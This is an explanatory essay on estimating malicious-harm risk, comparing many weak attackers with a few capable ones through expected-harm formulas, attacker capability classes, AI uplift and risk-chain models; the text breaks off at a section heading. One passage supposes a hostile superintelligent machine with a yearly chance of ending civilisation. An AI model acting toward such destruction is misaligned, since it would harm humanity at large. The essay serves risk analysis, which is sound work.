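# Many weak attackers or a few capable ones: how to assess the risk of malicious harm

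## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Malicious harm is damage that people do on purpose, through fraud, theft, sabotage, terrorism or war. Governments, insurers and the makers of dangerous tools try to estimate how much of it to expect so they can decide what to protect and what to restrict access to. Analysts disagree about whether most of the danger comes from the many people who each do a little damage or from the very few who could do an enormous amount. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects the danger from both groups, because a model that drafts a scam email for a beginner may also help a trained hacker break into a power station.

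A million frauds of a thousand dollars each cost a billion dollars, and an insurer can predict next year's total fairly well from last year's. An attack that kills a million people has no such record and may never happen, but if it does, the loss will far exceed that of decades of fraud on that scale. Anyone with a limited budget for protection has to weigh the two against each other.

### Expected harm and its four factors

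The usual common scale is expected harm: the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its damage. For malicious harm it helps to split the sum by actor class, meaning a group of potential attackers with similar skill and resources:

*Expected harm = the sum, over all actor classes, of (number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success)*

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) merges the first two into a yearly volume of attacks. In the US National Academies' older *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, total risk is the sum, over biological agents, of each agent's probability times its expected consequence. An agent's relative risk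 is its share of that total. Calculating the same share for each class of attackers shows which class contributes most to the risk.

Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose 100,000 fraudsters each try 100 victims a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1,000. The result is a million frauds and $1 billion in losses a year. Now suppose ten groups want to kill on a mass scale, each tries once a decade, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and each success kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, although nobody dies in 999 years out of a thousand.

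Police and banks can count most of what goes into the fraud figure. The expected death toll depends on the one-in-a-thousand chance, which nobody has measured. If the true chance is one in a hundred thousand, the expected toll drops to ten deaths a year, and if it is one in ten, it rises to 100,000. Comparing the two harms also requires a common unit. Anterola and colleagues count cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, and they note that analysts can convert between the two with the "value of a statistical life", which is derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death.

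"How many bad actors are there?" concerns the first factor, while "How bad could the worst of them be?" concerns the last factor, and for one class only. A confident answer to one question does not answer the other, and people who seem to disagree on this subject have often answered different questions.

### Capability, intent and uplift

Two properties of attackers determine most of the values in the formula. Capability is the skill, resources and access that determine how much damage an actor could do. It affects both the chance of success and the damage per success. Intent is an actor's willingness to cause harm, including mass harm. It affects how many people count as actors and how often they try. A skilled virologist with no intent to harm anyone therefore adds nothing to the sum, and a would-be mass murderer who cannot carry out a plan adds very little.

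Official methods also consider the state of the target. In the British Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, assessors combine the intent of malicious actors, their capability and the vulnerability of their potential targets into one likelihood score. According to the US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon, as reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)*, the common measure of vulnerability to intentional attacks is the likelihood that an attack succeeds, given that someone attempts it. Vulnerability by this measure depends on both the attacker and the defender.

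That chance of success usually depends on several steps. A risk chain is the sequence of steps that an attacker must complete for an attack to succeed, and the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the steps before. An attacker who faces six steps at 50 percent each has an overall chance of under 2 percent. Multiplying the chances also limits how much help at one step can matter. If an attacker already gets through the planning step nine times in ten, perfect planning advice raises the overall chance by only about a ninth. Drawing on biology, Anterola and colleagues caution that when an attacker has several routes through a step, an analyst who models only one will understate the danger.

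Uplift is the amount by which a tool, such as an AI model, increases an actor's speed, chance of success or the damage they cause. Novice uplift is uplift to people without relevant training, and expert uplift is uplift to people who already have that training. Murray and colleagues also divide uplift by the factor it changes. Efficacy uplift raises the chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift raises the number of attacks, and target uplift raises the damage per success by letting attackers reach larger, richer or better-defended victims.

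All of these are differences from a baseline, so someone has to estimate the baseline. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts first estimate each risk factor for a world where attackers use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change as models score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

### The actor classes

The classes are novices, trained experts, organised groups and states. For cyberattacks, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND of who could steal an AI company's models, uses five finer classes. These "operational capacity" (OC) classes, reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describe the people, time and money behind a single operation.

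| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, insiders |
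| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The budget grows a millionfold from top to bottom. The classes mark points on a continuum. Strictly, they classify operations rather than people, so a capable gang that runs a careless, untargeted campaign counts as OC2 for that campaign. Murray and colleagues also apply them to actors, and an OC3 actor is one who can carry out an OC3 operation at most. They left out scenarios in which hobbyists attack critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally cannot do it. Low capability therefore limits the damage an attacker can do as well as the chance of success.

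Money and headcount are a poorer guide to an attacker's capability in biology. Anterola and colleagues rank biological attackers mainly by training and laboratory access. Their levels run from a novice with a basic science education, to someone with roughly a master's degree, to an expert team with doctorates and a laboratory, to a state programme. A lone virologist with a modest budget would rank near the bottom of RAND's table but fairly high on this scale.

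The number of attackers matters even for the rarest outcomes. RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation, and RAND warns that where many attempts are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance and the attempts are independent, a hundred of them give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A large class of weak attackers can therefore cause a catastrophe, provided that each member has some real chance of causing one.

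### Aggregate harm, extreme harm and heavy tails

Aggregate harm is the total damage from all malicious acts over a period, however small each one is. Extreme harm is damage from a single event large enough to count as a catastrophe by itself. The threshold is a choice. California's AI safety law SB 53, for instance, uses a threshold of one billion dollars in property damage from a single incident. The million frauds also total one billion dollars, but they would not meet this test because each one causes far less damage.

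This gap appears in a model by Anterola and colleagues. They estimated that public access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to cyber damage worldwide, before counting any help that AI gives defenders. About 73 percent of that came from the two lowest of their five attacker tiers, through phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords), business email fraud and common malicious software. Most of these attacks are individually far too small to be catastrophes. The 73 percent is also more an assumption than a finding. They started from a worldwide total of $500 billion and divided it among ten types of attack so that the parts would add up, and they call the dominance of low-skill attacks "a modelling choice".

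Whether extreme harm makes up much of aggregate harm depends on how event sizes are distributed. Human heights cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times the average height. Other quantities have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total. The best-known pattern of this kind is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size divides the number of events at least that large by the same factor, whether the step is from 10 deaths to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The tail index determines that factor, which is 100 for an index of 2 and 10 for an index of 1.

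The lower the index, the more the largest events contribute to the total death toll. At an index of 1, events that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people add as much to the total as events that kill between 10 and 100, because their greater size exactly offsets their rarity. Below 1, the largest events contribute most, and the average of past events becomes a poor predictor of future harm because one new event can exceed the sum of all previous ones. Researchers have fitted power laws to the death tolls of terrorist attacks, so malicious harm could follow this pattern.

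Another limitation of expected harm is that it treats one event with a thousand deaths as equal to a thousand events with one death each. Disaster aversion means giving the single event more weight. Someone who does so can agree with every number in the formula and still set different priorities.

### The two opposed arguments

People who doubt the extreme case point out that most offenders are inept and that their more ambitious plans tend to fail. They conclude that the risk from malicious people is either modest or comes from the large number of small offences.

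Their opponents answer that one capable actor is enough to cause a catastrophe, however many others fail. Averages are therefore misleading, because the average offender is not the one who would cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Both sides can be right about the factor they have in mind. The harder disagreement is over why catastrophic attacks have been so rare, which a count of failed plots cannot settle. If many people have had the intent but lacked the capability, a tool that supplies capability removes their main obstacle, and the ineptitude of past offenders is little reassurance. Uplift changes much less if hardly anyone with the capability has wanted to commit mass murder and hardly anyone without it would persist long enough to use such a tool well.

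### What each kind of evidence can show

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides research on the malicious use of AI into three stages: plausibility (can the system do the harmful task even once?), performance (how well does it do the task, compared with other means?) and observed use (do people use it for that task?).

The main method at the plausibility stage is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get the harmful result. Success proves that the result is possible, but failure is weaker evidence that it isn't, because a better prompt or an added tool might have brought out an ability the testers missed. Arguments about motive and ability, and mathematical models of who causes a catastrophe, also loosely belong to this stage. They can show that a danger is coherent and which quantities it depends on, but someone still has to measure those quantities.

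Controlled trials provide evidence of performance, and they are useful because they include a comparison group. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew attention from policymakers, but nobody had checked whether the chatbots did better than an ordinary search engine, so it could not show any uplift. Because the participants in trials are volunteers, a trial can measure capability but not how many people have bad intent or what they would choose to do.

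That requires data on observed use. Records of AI misuse provide it directly. Statistics on past attacks and case histories provide it for older tools, which helps set the baseline. Such records can also correct mistakes about which class of actor poses the threat. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals who used encryption to hide from the police.

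Observed use provides the least evidence about the most capable attackers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, so an analysis that relies on detected operations will underestimate the top classes of attacker. The damage factor is also hard to assess with Goldstein and Sastry's framework, which they built mainly to judge how likely misuse is. It covers severity mostly through the harm that investigators observe, so it offers little help with events that have never happened.

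Expert forecasts and quantitative risk models are meant to fill these gaps by combining evidence from the other stages, but they add no new observations. Goldstein and Sastry suggest forecasting as one way to project how future systems will be misused from how today's are, but they warn about its track record. In a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, most of the papers had a success rate below 50 percent.

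## Arguments from motive, ability and numbers

Most people who want to kill strangers are bad at it because they tend to be unskilled, impatient or unstable. A weapon that could kill thousands usually takes years of training, a steady temperament and often a team. People with that training also have careers and reputations to lose. Ability and motive are therefore negatively correlated, meaning someone who has one is less likely than average to have the other. People who doubt the extreme case think this explains why catastrophic attacks have been so rare and suggests they will stay rare.

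### From scarce skill to skill on demand

The argument holds only while the skill stays scarce. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, predicted that the skill would become common. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require neither, so that knowledge alone would be enough for mass destruction. He also feared that their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. He wrote that we were lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

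Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes up Joy's warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that anyone able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and that such people rarely want to kill on a mass scale. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people can carry out a school shooting but probably can't make a pathogen. Amodei lists exceptions, including Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, but notes that none of their attacks used a contagious agent. He worries that an AI model could coach an average person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support staff talk a customer through a repair. Someone with the loner's motive would then also have a virologist's ability.

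Invented numbers can illustrate how much this argument depends on the negative correlation between skill and motive. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the skill to cause a catastrophe and one in 10,000 wants to. If the two traits are unrelated, about 80 of the world's 8 billion people have both. If skilled people are ten times less likely to have the motive, the number is eight. A tool that gives everyone the skill raises it to 800,000 in either case. That is a 100,000-fold increase from eight, of which the correlation accounts for a factor of 10 and the spread of skill for a factor of 10,000. Evidence that experts are as likely as anyone else to want a catastrophe would therefore weaken Amodei's case only slightly.

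Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which is some evidence against the correlation. Amodei answers that selection would produce this pattern anyway, because if an attack requires high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, even if they are unusual among able people. This explains the pattern among successful attackers, but it works less well if the plotters who fail are also well educated.

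The security technologist Bruce Schneier explains the correlation differently in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (July 2026). Any doctor knows how to poison someone, and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives. Murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare, he argues, because long professional training also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from a tool skip that training and are often outsiders not bound by professional norms. Hacking provides a precedent. "Script kiddies", who understood little about computers, attacked systems with software others had written, and the number of potential attackers grew as the software spread.

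On Schneier's account, people who newly gained the ability to do harm would be less restrained than today's experts, even if they were psychologically ordinary. Amodei sees the danger in a smaller group who already want to kill. But Schneier gives no figures for how often doctors or engineers turn to violence, and their good record may be partly because few people in any occupation are murderers.

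### The chance of at least one success

A short formula makes precise the reply that one success is enough, however inept the average attacker may be. Let each of N people independently have a chance p of carrying out a successful catastrophic attack in a given year. The chance that one particular person does not succeed is 1 − p. The chance that nobody succeeds is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one success is:

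*1 − (1 − p)^N*

If a billion people each have an independent one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 63 percent. Each person is almost harmless and would take a billion years, on average, to succeed.

When p is small, the chance of at least one success in a year depends almost entirely on N × p, the expected number of successes per year. That chance is 63 percent when the expected number is 1, 9.5 percent when it is 0.1 and 1 percent when it is 0.01. Ten people who each have a one-in-ten chance also have an expected number of 1, and their chance of at least one success is about 65 percent. A class of actors therefore matters in proportion to its size times its members' chance of success, so neither many weak attackers nor a few capable ones are always the greater risk. Even a very large class can add very little risk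 if its members are unlikely enough to succeed.

John Sotos, a physician and US Air Force colonel, used the same calculation to model civilisation's survival in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). If E people or groups can end civilisation and each has a yearly chance P of doing so, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he applies this model to molecular biologists who know how to cause a collapse. If P is one in a million, the median survival time is 231 years with 3,000 such biologists and 23 years with 30,000.

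The model also covers people whose P differs. Someone with three times the usual P counts as three ordinary people. This conversion works as long as nobody's P exceeds about 0.1. Sotos uses it to compare humans with a hostile superintelligent machine. Even if the machine had a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, it would add only as much risk as 50,000 more of his biologists.

Much depends on who belongs in E. Sotos includes only those who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale, which for nuclear weapons leaves about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biology, he considers who might be able to use a future technique. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.56 million people published papers on genetic techniques, and about 180,000 of them published five or more. He accepts that far fewer actually engineer organisms. But if new methods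 gave 10,000 people the means, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of causing collapse, the chance of collapse would reach 1 percent within ten years.

### Where the calculation is weakest

Nobody has measured p. In the billion-person example, a p ten times higher makes a success almost certain within the year, and one a hundred times lower cuts the chance to 1 percent. Sotos's one in a million is also an assumption, and he suspects that it is too low. An analyst also cannot safely assume that everyone in a large population has some tiny positive chance of success. A person who cannot complete every link of the risk chain has a p of zero, and if that is true of everyone, the expected number of successes is zero however large the population. An expected number of 1 would also mean an attack in most years. No individual or small group has yet killed a million people, so for attacks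 of that size the example can only describe a future in which the means have spread.

The assumption of independence also matters, because people's chances depend partly on facts they all share, such as whether a workable method exists. Suppose there is a 50 percent probability that one does, and that each of the billion people has a two-in-a-billion chance of success if it exists and no chance if it doesn't. The average p is still one in a billion, but the chance of at least one success drops from 63 to 43 percent, because the successes are concentrated in the cases where the method works. Differences between individuals have the opposite effect. As Sotos points out, a single capable person who is certain to act makes the collapse certain, however harmless everyone else is.

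Attackers also imitate each other. Amodei observes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooters in the 1990s and 2000s, although no new technology explains the change. He thinks murderers copied whatever was "popular". Imitation produces long quiet periods followed by clusters of attacks, so a quiet period is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if attackers acted independently. Other successful attacks might quickly follow the first.

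Deterrence and policing both reduce p. The threat of punishment works on most people but not on the apocalyptic residual. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each made one attempt and police stopped 99.9 percent of the attempts, eight would still get through.

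How realistic such a success rate is depends on the attack. Bostrom asks how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether police can tell them apart from legitimate work. Police have many opportunities to stop a team that spends a year buying equipment and recruiting members, but very few to stop a person who needs only an afternoon at home. To stop attacks that need so little preparation, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and AI analyses the recordings in real time. He does not argue that such a system would be desirable overall, and acknowledges that it could help a future government become totalitarian.

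### How numbers and severity trade off

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crime and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

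He describes several ways for a world to be vulnerable. The one that concerns small attackers is the Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology fits this description if almost anyone can do moderate damage with it, or if doing extreme damage with it takes only a fair amount of skill and effort. The loss of a city counts as moderate on this scale.

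Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and it later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. In this "easy nukes" world, one person could destroy a city but would struggle to destroy hundreds of them. Civilisation would still be in danger, because hundreds of people, motivated by anything from ideology and revenge to extortion and curiosity, would each destroy one without needing to coordinate. Bostrom also considers two variations that change the difficulty and the damage.

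| Scenario | What one attack takes | Damage from one success | Successes needed for devastation | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | One person with common materials | A city | Hundreds | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | A blast of a few kilotons | Hundreds or more | Perhaps not quite |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | Billions of deaths | One | Yes |

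The last two scenarios involve the same effort by the same kind of team. In the bomb scenario, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, although well-resourced terrorist groups would become much more dangerous. In the pathogen scenario, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years, because one success by a single group would be enough.

The risk depends heavily on how many successful attacks the harm requires. By the earlier formula, if attackers are expected to succeed once a year on average, the chance of at least one success in a given year is 63 percent, but the chance of five or more is only about 0.4 percent. Low average capability among attackers is therefore real protection against a technology that would take hundreds of successful attacks to devastate civilisation, but much less against one that would take a single success.

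The same distinction affects how much it would help to have fewer people with apocalyptic motives. Bostrom guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so devastation might take one attacker, ten, a hundred or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the group prevents devastation only if the number needed falls between the group's new size and its old one, which is a small part of that range.

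This estimate suits a technology that almost anyone can use. But if the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year, halving the number of attackers nearly halves the chance of at least one success that year, from 9.5 to 4.9 percent. Bostrom accepts a similar point about the first years of a dangerous technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it and employers can screen them.

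This all assumes that such a technology is possible. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson replied that he had not yet seen a data series showing that individuals and small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

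This is a serious problem for the claim that individuals are growing steadily more destructive, but less of a problem for the claim that a sudden discovery could let one person cause a catastrophe. The physicist Michael Nielsen illustrates the second possibility in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain thinly coated in oxide. Fire is almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would have good reason to think a planet-wide blaze impossible. Once they understood the chemistry, one of them could start it with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen thinks that many disputes about catastrophic risk come down to whether such "recipes for ruin" exist on Earth, which neither a record of past attacks nor a thought experiment can settle.

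### Whether people would use the ability

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely heard, is that people who have a method may not use it. The people who would gain most from AI are unskilled and disturbed, and their behaviour is hard to predict. A biological attack might not appeal to them because it could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It might also take months of work even with an AI model's help, and most disturbed people may lack the patience.

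Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on". Motives can change for any reason or none, as shifts in the fashion for murder suggest, and attackers have already used AI models in attacks that did not involve biology. Some ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, have invested a great deal of time and effort. Advances in biology might also add a new motive by making it possible to target people of a particular ancestry. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means become widespread. But he stresses that the motive "only has to materialize once", and over a few years and millions of people, he sees a serious risk of an attack that could kill millions.

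Part of this answer is about a different group from the one in the objection. Patient ideologues are far fewer than disturbed loners, so an argument that relies on them has a smaller N and needs a higher p. They are also more likely to work in groups, which police can infiltrate. If the danger comes mainly from ideologues, it depends on whether AI can make a committed but unqualified group competent. If it comes mainly from loners, it depends more on how much patience the task requires, and each improvement in AI that shortens the work would weaken the objection.

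Amodei is still closer to the view that many weak attackers pose the greater risk. He worries most about powerful actors when the danger is a seizure of power, because whoever seizes power must overcome everyone else. But when the danger is destruction and attack is much easier than defence, he writes that defenders face "the most numerous threats", which are likely to be small actors.

### How common the intent is

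Bostrom's figure of more than one in a million is a judgement about human diversity, and he cites no count. Researchers had hardly tried to produce one, and Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, found surprisingly little discussion of who would cause an existential catastrophe if they had the means. Any count also depends on which goals qualify. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres distinguishes four: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a global war, and causing human extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these goals. People who want everyone dead are therefore only part of the group that matters, because someone who wants to kill a large part of humanity could also devastate civilisation.

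In surveys, far more than one person in a million expresses hostile attitudes. Kevin Arceneaux and colleagues developed a scale for the "need for chaos", a wish to disrupt or tear down the existing order. About 20 percent of people score high on it, but according to PsyPost, the researchers think many of them want to rebuild institutions without violence. Arceneaux told Science News, in *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, that a smaller group scores highest and wants both to burn society down and to destroy beautiful things. An article that Brewminate ran in 2025 describes a later survey of 1,600 Americans, who were asked, for instance, whether they fantasised about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group could start again.

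Personality research gives similarly high figures. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples of adults and estimated that 4.5 percent have psychopathy. The estimate was only 1.2 percent with a stricter checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour. In Moshagen and colleagues' dataset of more than 37,000 people, nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them.

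None of these figures can be used as an estimate of p. Agreeing with a survey statement takes no effort, and wishing to see a few enemies suffer is very different from being willing to kill millions of strangers. The surveys are also far too small to find members of the apocalyptic residual. If one person in a million belongs to it, a survey of 37,000 has less than a 4 percent chance of including even one, and respondents who answer carelessly or as a joke would vastly outnumber the real cases. The surveys do show that hostility is common enough for the number of potential attackers to grow considerably if circumstances led more people to act on it.

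The astronomer Milan Ćirković develops this possibility in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, since people's experiences change who belongs to it. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of the residual. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. His main illustration is fictional, and he does not estimate the size of the effect.

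If he is right, the simple formula leaves out a harmful effect of policing. Surveillance that drifts towards totalitarianism could create more of the people it is meant to stop. A system that intercepts half of all attacks but doubles the number of people who attempt them leaves the expected number of successes unchanged. Ćirković therefore recommends deradicalisation and limits on totalitarian movements, to reduce the number of attackers directly. Bostrom's estimate implies that this would achieve little once almost anyone could destroy a city, but it would achieve much more while the means are still hard to obtain and the expected number of successes is well below one.

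## Mathematical models of which actors cause a catastrophe

Whether weak or capable actors are more likely to cause a catastrophe depends on how fast the number of people falls as skill rises, compared with how fast the chance of success increases. Most attempts to model this concern biology, the field with the most disagreement about weak attackers.

### Novices against experts

The simplest model divides people into two classes, novices and experts. In an online exchange in 2026, a commenter supposed that one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the opportunity. Among 300 million Americans, that makes 300 people, nearly all of them novices. If 200,000 Americans have a doctorate in biology, the same rate gives an average of 0.2 dangerous experts, which means there is about an 82 percent chance that the country has none.

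The dangerous novices outnumber the dangerous experts by 1,500 to one, which gives the break-even point:

*300 × (expected harm per novice) > 0.2 × (expected harm per expert)*

Novices are the greater danger only if the expected harm from one novice is more than 1/1,500 of the expected harm from one expert. Suppose an expert's attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, each novice tries as often as each expert, and successful attacks by either do equal damage. Novices are then the greater danger if each of their attempts has a better than one-in-15,000 chance of success. If an expert's success would kill ten times as many people as a novice's, that threshold rises to one in 1,500.

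Many crimes are easy enough that a novice's chance of success exceeds this break-even point. For a task with several difficult stages, an untrained person's chance could easily be far below one in 15,000, so experts can still matter when novices outnumber them 1,500 to one. The ratio also assumes that experts are as willing to kill as anyone else. If they are ten times less willing, the expected number of expert attackers falls to 0.02 and the break-even point to one in 15,000.

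An AI model that multiplied everyone's chance of success by the same factor would raise the total harm but leave each class of attacker's share unchanged. Novices' share would grow only if their chance of success rose by a larger factor than that of other attackers. The commenter was responding to the claim that expert uplift matters more because it comes first. That claim is about timing, so counting the attackers in each class can't answer it.

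A bigger problem is that two classes leave out everyone in between, such as a biology graduate who never did research but is very good at using AI. People also move between classes. *DIY biology a risk in the making*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating the gap between amateurs and trained biologists as fixed, because community laboratories bring the two together and run practical workshops, and anyone can take full university courses online. A better model would let capability vary continuously.

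### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson built a mathematical model of biological attacks. They asked, in effect, how powerful the perpetrator of an attack would probably be.

The model has three parts. The first is the number of actors at each level of power, which follows a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. The second is the chance of passing a single step, which rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors almost always fail, very strong ones almost always pass, and in between a little more power makes a large difference. A standard curve of this shape is the logistic function:

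*s(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))*

Here x is the actor's power, m is the power at which the chance is one half, and k sets how steep the curve is. The third part is a risk chain of N independent steps, from the intent to attack through to the biological event, so the chance of completing it is s(x) multiplied by itself N times. The likely perpetrator's power then has this distribution:

*share of perpetrators with power x ∝ (number of actors with power x) × s(x)^N*

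The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula multiplies by the number of actors once but by the chance of passing a step N times, so a modest advantage at each step can outweigh an enormous disadvantage in numbers if the chain is long. Suppose there are R times as many weak actors as strong ones, and a strong actor is r times as likely as a weak one to pass any given step. The strong become the more likely source of a catastrophe once r^N exceeds R, which happens when N is greater than log R ÷ log r. In the two-class example, R is 1,500. If an expert passes each step half the time and a novice one time in ten, r is 5 and experts are the more likely source when there are five or more steps.

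Sandberg and Nelson's main result is that a very powerful actor would probably be the one to cause a catastrophe, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps needed to cause one falls, weaker actors "can quickly overtake more powerful actors" as the likely source.

The most likely perpetrator is not necessarily the most powerful actor, because the chance of passing a step cannot exceed 100 percent. Over twelve steps, an actor who never fails is only about 3.5 times as likely to succeed as one who passes each step 90 percent of the time. If actors who never fail are more than 3.5 times rarer than those who pass 90 percent of the time, the second group is still the more likely source.

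### What happens when steps disappear

The answer can change sharply, as a hypothetical population with three classes of actors shows. It has a million weak actors who pass each step one time in ten, 1,000 medium actors who pass half the time, and ten strong actors who pass nine times in ten. Each actor makes one attempt, and the table gives the expected number of successes.

| Steps in the chain | Weak (1,000,000 actors, 0.1 per step) | Medium (1,000 actors, 0.5 per step) | Strong (10 actors, 0.9 per step) | Likeliest source |
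|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 250 | 8 | Weak |
| 4 | 100 | 63 | 7 | Weak |
| 6 | 1 | 16 | 5 | Medium |
| 8 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 4.3 | Strong, narrowly |
| 12 | 0.000001 | 0.24 | 2.8 | Strong |

The actors are the same in every row. When an attack takes two steps, weak actors carry out more than 97 percent of the successful attacks. When it takes twelve, the ten strong actors carry out about 92 percent and the million weak ones almost none.

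A tool can remove a step by doing the work itself or by ensuring that anyone who uses it succeeds at that step. Removing one step multiplies the weak actors' successes by 10, the medium actors' by 2 and the strong actors' by about 1.1. Cutting the chain from six steps to four raises total successes from about 22 to about 170, and the weak actors' share from 5 percent to nearly 60 percent. The mathematical case for worrying about weak actors is that they fail at more steps, so they gain more from each step removed.

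A tool that partly helps with every step can be more dangerous than one that makes a single step certain. If a tool doubles a weak actor's chance of success at each of six steps, from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected number of successes among all weak actors rises from 1 to 64. Making one step certain would raise it only to 10.

Whether AI removes steps in an attack or only makes them easier is an empirical question, and the answer changes with the technology. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, Walsh (2024) gave attackers with and without AI the same steps, on the grounds that the tools of the time could not reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. That judgement was about AI in June 2024, and an analyst would have to make it again for any newer system.

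The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Suppose a new check adds one step to the chain, and the three classes of attacker get past it at their usual rates. The check prevents 89 percent of successful attacks if the chain had two steps, but only 13 percent if it had twelve, because most attackers who get through twelve steps can also pass the check. Sandberg and Nelson therefore stress that steps should be hard to bypass as well as difficult.

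### When one step is much harder than the others

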